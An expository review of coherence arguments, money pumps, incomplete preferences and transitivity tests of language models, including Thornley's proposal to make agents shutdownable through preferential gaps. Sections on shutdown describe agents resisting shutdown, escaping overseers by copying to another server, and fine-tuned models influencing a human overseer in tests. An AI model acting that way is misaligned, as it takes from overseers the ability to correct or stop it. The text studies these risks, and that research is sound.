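An agent that foresaw the second payment would not make the first, so this pump also works only on a myopic agent. Gustafsson's version can exploit an agent that plans ahead. If we adapt it to the same prizes, the switch starts at the $5 million gamble, and the trader offers to lock it there for a penny. The agent knows that if the switch is unlocked and the coin comes up tails, it will choose to move the switch to the certain $1 million. Before the flip, it prefers the 45% chance of $5 million, so it pays for the lock. It could have had the same chance for free by never touching the switch.

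This pump relies heavily on the assumption that only what is still possible matters, so once the coin has come up tails, the agent must ignore that it might have come up heads. Even with this assumption, the pump only rules out complete reversals, in which the agent prefers X to Y but prefers the lottery containing Y to the one containing X. The independence axiom also excludes agents that prefer X to Y but are indifferent between the two lotteries. To rule out these agents, Gustafsson has to add completeness, transitivity and the principle that making a prize worse makes the lottery worse.

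His argument for continuity uses only something close to a money pump. An agent that will pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of death, however small, pays a lot for almost nothing. But it does get a slightly lower chance of death, so it has not paid for something it could have kept for free.

### From exploitation to expected utility

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro used expected utility theory to predict how advanced AI systems would behave. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that self-improving systems will tend to represent their goals as utility functions and to approximate rational economic behaviour, unless something counteracts the tendency. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) includes his example of a chess program that we also want to play checkers. When the two goals conflict, the program has to decide how much weight to give each, and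 a utility function can encode the answer. Combined with Yudkowsky's later work, this led to an argument that we can state in three steps:

1. Sufficiently capable agents avoid exploitation.
2. An agent can avoid exploitation only if its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will behave as if they maximise expected utility.

Yudkowsky's version works without a dishonest trader. A hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Suppose he buys a liver transplant for $1,000,000, which saves one life, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would have saved three. Buying the machine instead would have saved two more lives and left him $900,000. In general, if no single price per life fits his decisions, he could save more people with the same money, setting aside complications with purchases too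 large for the remaining budget. This is a strong argument when we know what an agent is trying to achieve, as we assume here.

Yudkowsky says that his demonstrations are not proofs and refers readers to a family of "coherence theorems". Critics object that none of these theorems shows that only expected utility maximisers avoid exploitation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not address what agents lose by violating the axioms. The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is more relevant. Roughly, it shows that if no other decision rule does at least as well as yours in every circumstance and better in some, then your rule maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences over results are complete and transitive. The money pumps do connect violations to losses, but only given the assumptions above.

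Defenders reply that we can use money pumps to establish completeness and transitivity, and then apply Wald's theorem. They argue that an agent with no preference between two options won't object to swapping one for the other, so a trader can use such swaps to complete a cycle. The critics answer that an agent can protect itself by remembering which options it has turned down and never accepting anything worse than one of them.

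Part of this dispute is about whether the agent knows which trades it will be offered. The agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C, may pick C when offered A or C. It then pays a penny to move to B and another to move to A, which it could have had for nothing. An agent that knows these offers are coming will pick A at the start, because picking C would leave it with A and two pence less. But AI systems will often not know which offers are coming, and then the money pump works. One of the critics later conceded that this may be a reason to expect transitive preferences in advanced systems. An agent that loses money because it could not foresee the trades need not be irrational, but training and competition act on its losses either way.

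The claim that capable agents avoid exploitation is also open to doubt. Company boards face strong competition and often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose three directors rank three sites for a factory:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Leeds | Turin | Lyon |
| Ben | Turin | Lyon | Leeds |
| Cleo | Lyon | Leeds | Turin |

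A majority prefers Leeds to Turin, a majority prefers Turin to Lyon, and a majority prefers Lyon to Leeds. Companies still vote, presumably because such cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

To run a money pump, an outsider has to know the agent's preferences, control its options, and have no easier way to take its money. Fraud and better information about prices work just as well against agents with consistent preferences. Removing a cycle therefore protects an agent against only one unusual kind of loss, and the effort could have gone into improving something else.

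An agent may also have reasons not to remove its own cycles. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and can build a successor without the cycle. The successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, which the original agent considers worse.

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. He adds that if a machine is much more capable than we are, we may not notice its remaining inconsistencies, so we may as well model it as coherent. This argument applies only to inconsistencies that people cannot find, but tests have revealed many inconsistencies in current language models.

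### How strong the pressure is

Katja Grace defends a weaker conclusion in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). She argues that the possibility of loss puts some pressure on agents to become more coherent, but that an agent will change itself in response only under several conditions. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if the problem lies in how all its preferences fit together. The likely losses must be large enough to be worth addressing. The agent must treat a loss as a reason to change, though it could instead conclude that losing the money was fine because every trade was an improvement. It must also be able to alter its own preferences. Developers could make the change for it, but their main aim would be to align its preferences with their own, and any gain in coherence might be a by-product.

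Grace also thinks agents that become more coherent will usually become more goal-directed. Suppose an agent is indifferent between one red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen. It might trade fifteen blue balls for a red one and later trade the red one back for ten, losing five blue balls each time. If it settles on a rate of twelve, it wants much the same things as before and wastes less. It could also become coherent by developing a taste for the exact sequence of trades it happened to make, but that seems much less likely. Grace compares an incoherent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities, each undoing some of the others' work.

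This partly answers the triviality problem. The twitching robot is coherent, but an agent that starts out caring about money or points is unlikely to become such a robot by removing its inconsistencies. The argument still assumes that the agent starts with ordinary preferences, and Grace doesn't estimate how strong the pressure is. AI Impacts says that, for all we know, it may be so weak "as to be often irrelevant".

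How strongly training discourages cyclic preferences probably depends on which losses occur during training. If an agent often meets the options in a cycle and loses reward each time it goes round, training will tend to remove the cycle. If those options never come up during training, the cycle doesn't reduce the agent's reward and may still be there when people start using the system.

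## Incomplete preferences

The money-pump arguments for transitivity don't cover an agent with a preferential gap, a pair of options that it neither ranks nor is indifferent between. A gap can look like indifference because the agent may choose either option in both cases. We can tell them apart by making one option slightly better, which philosophers call sweetening.

If someone is indifferent between two options, improving one makes them prefer it. For example, someone indifferent between two identical cups of coffee will take the left one if it comes with a free biscuit. Someone with a preferential gap also prefers neither option, but some improvements to one of them don't create a preference. Elliott Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the example of a customer with no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. She prefers mint with chocolate chips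 to plain mint, but still has no preference between mint with chips and pistachio. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to give pistachio the same number as both kinds of mint, and give mint with chips a higher number than plain mint.

A big enough change to one of the flavours would probably give her a preference. If the shop made the mint much worse by adding raisins, she would choose the pistachio. But the definition doesn't limit the size of a gap, so an agent could lack a preference between two options however much we improved one of them.

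### Describing gaps with several utility functions

Robert Aumann proved in 1962 that if an agent leaves some pairs of lotteries unranked but its preferences satisfy suitable versions of the other axioms, some utility function still agrees with every strict preference. But that function also ranks the pairs the agent doesn't, so we can't use it to tell which pairs those are. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a set of utility functions can describe such preferences exactly. The agent ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M if and only if L has at least as much expected utility as M on every function in the set. If L has more expected utility on some functions and M has more on others, the agent doesn't rank the two.

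In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) give an example with two utility functions. David and John have to choose a pizza together, and as a pair they count as preferring one topping to another only if each of them prefers it.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

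Together they rank eight of the ten pairs. They prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but have a gap between anchovy and each of those. A lottery with a 60% chance of sausage and a 40% chance of cheese is worth 2.4 to each of them, so together they prefer it to mushroom but have a gap between it and pepperoni.

This model predicts less than a single utility function does, because it makes no prediction about pairs that the functions rank differently. If we added a function for every possible ranking of the toppings, it would predict nothing. We need a further assumption to predict what the agent does when it has a gap. Wentworth and Lorell assume that it keeps what it already has, while Thornley assumes that it chooses at random.

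An observer who assumes that preferences are complete may mistake a missing preference for an error. People who rate the answers of language models usually have to pick the better of two, even if they can't compare them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that such a rater may choose differently when she sees the same pair again. A system that learns from her choices will then treat her as imperfectly rational, even though she was inconsistent only because she had to choose.

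### The pump and the rule that blocks it

Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. (In the pizza example, A is pepperoni, A− is mushroom and B is anchovy.) The agent starts with A, and a trader offers to swap A for B, and then B for A−. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both and end with A−, though it could have kept A. If it decides each swap by a coin toss, it ends with A− one time in four.

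This agent, unlike one with cyclic preferences, could have refused both swaps without acting against its preferences. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls such a money pump non-forcing. An agent whose preferences merely have gaps can lose in a non-forcing pump, but Petersen proves that no sequence of known offers can force it into a loss, even if it never looks ahead.

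The agent can avoid the non-forcing pump too by never taking an option worse than one it turned down earlier. Once it has traded A for B, it refuses A− and keeps B. This rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, because it only settles choices that those preferences leave open.

The rule requires memory. An agent that gave up A to get B must refuse A−, while an agent that started with B may accept it. So two agents with the same preferences and holdings can respond differently to the same offer, and an observer who knows only what they hold can't predict which will accept. The memory can be small. If the agent has turned down both pepperoni and mushroom, it only needs to remember pepperoni, because anything worse than mushroom is also worse than pepperoni. It never has to remember more options than there are in the largest group where every pair is a gap, which for the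 pizzas is two. But a language model that handles each offer in a new session, with no record of earlier ones, can't follow the rule.

Petersen's formal version of the rule compares whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable, and picks one that was not worse than any of the others at any earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with an outcome worse than one available from the start. The result holds for agents that choose the best-looking plan afresh at each step and for agents that reason backwards from the last choice. If there are chance events, the result for the first type also requires that the probability of each event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

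Thornley sets aside Gustafsson's view that resolute agents are irrational, because a designer only needs an agent that can stick to a plan. The money pump gives such an agent no reason to complete its preferences.

### Whether an agent would close its own gaps

An agent might have a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Wentworth and Lorell treat David and John as subagents (parts of a single agent), each with a veto over any trade. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. So they can never go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

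They can do better by signing a contract to give up some of their vetoes. Suppose that over 100 evenings they expect to be offered anchovy for mushroom on 30, and pepperoni for anchovy on 60. If both give up their vetoes completely, David gains 2 units of utility on each of 30 evenings and loses 1 on each of 60, so he gets nothing out of it. Instead, John gives up his veto, and they toss a coin when they sign to decide whether David gives up his. On average they now swap mushroom for anchovy 30 times and anchovy for pepperoni 30 times:

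| | Mushroom to anchovy, 30 evenings | Anchovy to pepperoni, 30 evenings on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | +60 | −30 | +30 |
| John | −30 | +60 | +30 |

They eat anchovy as often as before, mushroom 30 times less and pepperoni 30 times more. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third option. If no three options fit this pattern, we can treat every gap as indifference, and a utility function describes the agent. They conclude that agents with gaps will tend to make commitments or change themselves until they maximise a single utility function.

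Wentworth and Lorell also list problems with the argument. The subagents ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this makes sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences in advance. The subagents must also expect the same offers, since otherwise there may be no contract that both find attractive. The value of a pizza may also depend on what the subagents can later trade it for, in which case a contract about fixed preferences is not enough.

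Petersen's result weakens the case for a contract. An agent with David and John's joint preferences could plan ahead. If it has mushroom and knows that it can trade this for anchovy and then trade the anchovy for pepperoni, it won't keep the mushroom, because it prefers pepperoni. It may stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, and the gap between these two remains. David and John lose out because they veto trades one at a time. This is an assumption about how they choose and doesn't follow from having gaps.

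Petersen then considers whether an agent that follows the rule will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, a worry he calls trammelling. For example, the agent that gave up A for B used to have a gap between B and A−, but it now always refuses A−. Someone who met it at this point would conclude that it prefers B. As the agent turns down more options, the rule may determine more of its choices.

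Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still chose the hay arbitrarily. In the same way, an agent that carries out one of several acceptable plans has not acquired a new preference. This argument requires the agent to know which choices might come later. For agents that don't, Petersen proves that, without chance events, gaps in their preferences close only if new options appear. Even then, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the gaps can close, however many choices the agent makes.

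The mule is a good answer if we only want the agent's original choice to be arbitrary. It is less reassuring if we need a particular preference gap to affect behaviour late in a long task, because an earlier choice may already have determined what the agent does.

### Using gaps to make agents allow shutdown

Thornley wants to give AI agents preferential gaps so that they don't resist when people shut them down. It is hard to prevent this resistance in an agent with complete preferences. Suppose such an agent prefers running for a year and earning $2 to running for a year and earning $1. It could also run for a day and earn nothing. If it is indifferent between the one-day run and the $1 year, it must prefer the $2 year to the one-day run, which gives it a reason to delay shutdown. If it is indifferent between the one-day run and the $2 year, it must prefer the one-day run to the $1 year,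 which gives it a reason to hasten shutdown. A useful agent has many preferences like the one for $2 over $1, so if its preferences are complete, it will nearly always care when it shuts down.

Thornley therefore gives up completeness. Benavoli and colleagues instead propose giving up continuity, by ranking obedience to a shutdown instruction above any amount of success at the task. A trajectory is everything that happens from when the agent starts until it shuts down. Under Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. No improvement to a trajectory, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a shorter or longer one. Thornley thinks POST will be easier to train than a general aversion to resisting shutdown. We can observe how long an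 agent ran, but deciding whether it manipulated its user or just pleased him requires complicated human judgements.

Thornley argues that choosing at random between different lengths would not lead an agent to resist shutdown half the time, because an agent in the real world never chooses between lengths that are guaranteed. Its actions only change the probability of each length, and a competent agent gives every length some probability whatever it does. If it gave a length zero probability, it could never revise this in the light of evidence, and it would bet everything against that length for no gain.

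To work out how POST agents choose between such lotteries, Thornley adds the assumption that a competent agent won't give anything up to make one option more likely than another when it has no preference between them. For example, if you have no preference between five flavours of ice cream and a wheel will pick one for you, you wouldn't pay the shop assistant a dollar to make one flavour more likely. If the agent also has no preference between lotteries over different lengths, then it never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this property Neutrality.

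For example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting, whether shutdown comes early or late. The neutral agent allows shutdown even though it has a goal its developers never intended.

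Neutrality doesn't cover cases in which one action is better if shutdown comes early and another is better if it comes late. Under some further conditions, Thornley proves a stronger result, Neutrality+, that does. The agent adds up its expected utilities for each possible shutdown time, ignoring how likely its action makes each one. If one action yields 5 paperclips with early shutdown and 3 with late, and another yields 1 and 6, the agent chooses the first, by 8 to 7. It acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't influence when it shuts down. Neutrality+ ranks all the lotteries that Thornley expects an agent to face after training, so he describes such an agent's preferences as complete in practice. If he is right, trammelling matters less for this proposal, because the agent's preferences will have no gaps for it to fill.

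The proof that neutral agents allow shutdown also assumes that, for every way of resisting, there is some way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for the agent at every length and better at one. Suppose the agent can escape its overseers by copying itself to a faster server, where it would make more paperclips per day. The assumption still holds if the agent could use the faster server without escaping. If it can use the server only by escaping, the assumption may fail, and the proof then no longer rules out resistance.

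In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this way of reasoning resembles a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you are jailed, you would rather have kept your money. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that the reasoning fails for people because they prefer paying and staying out of trouble to not paying and getting into it. His agent has no corresponding preference for a longer trajectory. This answers the charge of bad reasoning, but the agent may still be less useful. For example, if a fall down the stairs counts as shutdown, a neutral delivery robot won't take a slower route to avoid falling.

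### Training agents to have gaps

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train POST in small grid worlds. In their main example, an agent has four moves to collect coins, and can gain four more by stepping on a button. The best coin it can reach in four moves is worth 2, and with the extra moves it can reach one worth 3. It plays the same grid 64 times in a row without remembering earlier runs. Its reward for a coin is

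λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, and i is the number of the current run. N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is 0.9. Suppose the agent chose the longer length in its first two runs. In the third, it gets 0.9 times the usual reward if it chooses that length again, and 1.11 times if it switches. It can't remember which length it has chosen less often, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as possible in the time it has.

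Thornley and colleagues scored agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 bit for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. After 131,072 runs, agents with the new reward scored 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 and 0.94.

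Developers can't always calculate m for a realistic task, so Thornley and colleagues also left it out and varied the value of one coin. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. This is a loose standard, since an agent that chooses the same length 89% of the time scores 0.5. They trained new agents for each coin value, so they did not test whether an agent keeps its gap when someone sweetens one of its options after training.

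All these agents were tested on the grid they had trained on. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new grids. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written descriptions of similar choices and tested it with higher coin values.

| System, tested on new cases | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
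|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

The networks with the new reward were also more useful on new grids, although they had done worse on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept these networks from fitting the training grids too closely. The language model had a much easier task. It picked one of five listed actions, and the prompts differed only in the coin values and the order of the actions.

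The usefulness score leaves out part of what a user would care about. Thorstad describes a grid in which an agent can collect one coin in two moves, or press a button and collect more in five. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand coins, and still gets the maximum usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins collected would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "usefulness". They plan to test whether agents trained for Neutrality+ do well on that measure.

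They also gave the language model 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer. Doing so offered a higher expected reward but reduced oversight, while leaving the overseer alone offered a higher reward for any given run length. Models with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, compared with 47% for models with the new reward. This is a large drop, but a neutral agent would never influence the overseer here. The 47% rate is about what we would expect if the model had learned to choose at random between long and short runs and treated this as another such choice.

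## Random choice and inconsistent preference

Thornley's agents choose at random between long and short runs because their developers train them to. Ordinary language models also choose partly at random, because a sampling procedure picks each token using the probabilities the model gives to every token in its vocabulary. Asked to choose between A and B, a model might answer A 70% of the time. It can pick A over B, B over C and C over A, then answer differently when asked the same three questions again.

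A cycle like this may arise because the model follows one ranking but makes errors, because it switches between several transitive rankings, or because its preferences really form a cycle. The axiom of transitivity isn't stated in terms of choice probabilities, so we need versions that are to tell these explanations apart. Below, P(A, B) is the probability that an agent picks A in a forced choice between A and B, so P(B, A) = 1 − P(A, B).

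### One ranking with errors

Suppose an agent has a single ranking and picks the higher-ranked option of any pair at least half the time. Its choices then satisfy weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(A, B) ≥ ½ and P(B, C) ≥ ½, then P(A, C) ≥ ½

Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, describes weak stochastic transitivity as one of the least restrictive versions of transitivity for random choices. An agent can satisfy it while choosing against its ranking 49% of the time. A stricter version requires the agent to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair of options.

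Even a few random errors can produce cycles in the choices of an agent whose preferences are transitive. If the agent errs on each pair independently with probability ε, and we ask about each pair once, a share ε(1 − ε) of triples will be cycles on average. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a paper on a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when these models act as judges. If these are shares of all triples, error rates of about 5%, 14% and 19% would explain them, even if none of the models had cyclic preferences.

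The Bradley–Terry model adds an assumption about how often errors happen. It gives each option a utility u and sets

P(A, B) = e^(βu(A)) / (e^(βu(A)) + e^(βu(B)))

A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each option with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's utility. The rationality parameter β determines how reliably the agent picks the better option. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, the agent picks A 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. The agent errs most often when the options have similar utilities. Choices alone don't determine β, because doubling it and halving every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. Statisticians therefore usually set β = 1 in the two-option case, which is called the Bradley–Terry model.

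Under this model, we can multiply odds along a ranking. If the agent picks A over B at odds of 2 to 1, and B over C at 2 to 1, it picks A over C at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. Researchers often use the formula to fit utilities to an AI model's choices or to infer an agent's goals, but their estimates can be wrong if the agent's errors follow a different pattern.

### A mixture of rankings

*Transitivity of preferences* gives an example in which an agent never makes an error but violates weak stochastic transitivity. A student regularly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She teaches in a different building each day and picks whichever place is closer to it.

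| Day | Her ranking | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Most common choice | | A, 2/3 | B, 2/3 | C, 2/3 |

Over many weeks, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her ranking is transitive every day, but these majorities form a cycle, as the votes of the three company directors did.

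A random-utility model describes choices like hers. The agent's utilities vary from one occasion to the next, and each time it picks the option with the higher utility. This amounts to drawing a ranking from some probability distribution, so the model is a mixture of rankings. (Some authors use "random utility" more narrowly, for fixed utilities plus independent errors, which excludes the adviser.)

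A mixture can produce a majority cycle, but only a limited one. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The agent must therefore pick A over C at least as often as it draws a ranking with both of the other properties, which gives the triangle inequality:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

For the adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the limit. No mixture can produce a cycle in which all three majorities exceed two thirds.

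The student compares her with a colleague who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. His choices look more consistent than hers and satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce them, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1 and the limit is 1. If he were choosing by distance, he would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

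| P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(A, C) | One ranking with errors | Mixture of rankings | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 80% | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | Fits | Fails |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | Fits | Fails | Fails |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The probabilities in the last row suggest a preference cycle but don't prove one. An agent might rank A above C and still pick C 90% of the time because something about that question misleads it. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) addresses this problem in people by measuring response times. People answer faster and more consistently when they value two options very differently. Combining response times with choice frequencies can sometimes identify which option a person prefers, whatever the pattern of errors.

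Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied it to two datasets of choices between lotteries. Among the loops of options for which the method identified every preference, 19% in one dataset and 14% in the other involved truly cyclic preferences. In a typical cycle, people repeatedly gave up a little money for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for much more money, which took them back to the first lottery. This evidence is stronger than any in the earlier studies reviewed in *Transitivity of preferences*. The method has no obvious counterpart for a language model that answers with a single token, because the model does about as much computation for an easy choice as for a hard one.

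### Position bias

Language models can also be inconsistent because of position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears or what label it has. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models*, found a strong position bias in the models they tested, which often gave different answers when the order of two options was swapped. The models' preferences also changed when irrelevant options were present, and their rankings from best to worst didn't match their rankings from worst to best.

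Position bias can make choices look transitive. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and we list each pair in alphabetical order. Its answers fit the ranking A, B, C perfectly. If we reverse every pair, they fit C, B, A. If we pool the answers from both orders, every choice probability is 50%. This satisfies weak stochastic transitivity as a three-way tie, and also fits an equal mixture of the two rankings. The model passes all these tests even though its choices don't depend on what the options are. We have to compare its answers in the two orders to detect the bias.

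### A test with moral trade-offs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, made this comparison for five language models. They used one-sentence descriptions of acts that each violate one of seven moral principles. For example, a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats violates physical care, and an ambassador who jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans violates loyalty. The model had to choose the morally worse of two situations by answering "1" or "2".

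Wasson and colleagues wrote out all 21 pairs of the seven principles at six levels of severity and showed each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. They read the choice probabilities directly from the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token, so they did not need to sample answers over repeated trials. They then tested each set for weak stochastic transitivity, for the 90% version, and for a mixture. With seven options the triangle inequality is necessary but no longer sufficient for a mixture, so they checked whether any weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduced the 21 probabilities.

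| Model | One ranking, at least 50% | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture | Same ranking or violations in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

Sixty percent of the sets fitted a single ranking at least weakly, whereas a model choosing at random within each pair would fit a ranking in only about one set in 416. But only eight sets fitted a ranking decisively, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

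All 13 sets that fitted a mixture also fitted a single ranking, so none of the 60 resembled the adviser's choices, which several rankings can explain but one can't. The models may still switch rankings, because the mixture test is very strict for a model that is nearly certain of its answers. If a model picks A over B and B over C every time, it fits a mixture only if it also picks A over C every time, and 95% counts as a failure. Llama 4's one decisive set failed the mixture test. Wasson and colleagues also had exact probabilities, so they had no reason to excuse small deviations as sampling error, and a set could fail by a tiny margin.

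Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the list of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In eight of them, it also changed whether the model satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. At the fourth level of severity, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst in one order and second from the bottom in the other. At the fifth level, 20 of the 21 pairs in Llama 4's ranking were reversed. For each of those 20 pairs, its more probable answer was the same number, "1" or "2", in both orders. Both of its rankings were transitive, so a test in only one order would have made Llama 4 appear to have a consistent view of which wrongs are worse.

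Wasson and colleagues tested the models' first tokens with reasoning switched off, because they couldn't extract the probabilities after deliberation, so the results describe only immediate answers. Models that write out their reasoning may reach different conclusions, and Tak and colleagues found such models more consistent. The results also don't cover systems whose developers keep these probabilities private, such as Anthropic's Claude. The rankings are harder to interpret than the transitivity results, because human raters assigned the situations to principles and severity levels, and the models may classify them differently.

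### How averaging creates consistency

Researchers often average a model's answers over many prompts before looking for a ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and passed the mixture test. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do. Gemini passed the mixture test after averaging, although none of its 12 sets had passed individually.

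An average of mixtures of rankings is always a mixture, because we can combine the rankings behind them. But sets of probabilities that are not mixtures can also average to one that is. The colleague's probabilities of 90%, 90% and 70% are not a mixture of rankings, and neither are the 10%, 10% and 30% we get by reversing all three preferences. Their average is 50% for every pair, which is a mixture. Averaging over both orders of presentation has the same effect on a model with a strong position bias.

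Averaging can create a majority cycle too. Wasson and colleagues give an example with two sets:

| | P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(A, C) | Majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% | A, B, C |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% | B, C, A |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | None: A over B, B over C, C over A |

An averaged ranking may still help predict a model's average behaviour over the same mix of prompts, but it is a poor guide to what the model will do with one prompt. Wasson and colleagues write that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. Their detailed results confirm this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave at the fourth level of severity in both orders.

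### The 2025 transitivity benchmark

An earlier test had much more favourable results. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) asked ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to choose between simple gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. They used five sets of five gambles and six ways of writing the amounts and probabilities. For each combination, they compared both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model with a model that allows any choice probabilities.

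Only 11 of 600 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture model and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 involved model versions that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six used the format that combined percentages with dollar signs.

| | Song and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
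| Options | 5 gambles | 7 moral violations |
| Evidence for each pair | 20 sampled answers | Exact first-token probability |
| Order of presentation | Pooled before testing | Tested separately |
| What counts as a failure | Substantial statistical evidence | Any deviation |
| Failures, one ranking | 1 of 300 | 24 of 60 |
| Failures, mixture | 10 of 300 | 47 of 60 |

The two studies tested different models on different questions, so we can't attribute the gap to any one cause, but the method alone could account for much of it. Song and colleagues pooled answers from both presentation orders before testing, so a model that always picked the first gamble would have chosen each gamble in a pair 50% of the time and passed. A model that answered at random would also have passed, and its answers would have looked like good evidence for a mixture, since drawing all rankings equally often also gives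 50% for every pair. Random answers may be one reason the mixture model did best for the base versions of Llama.

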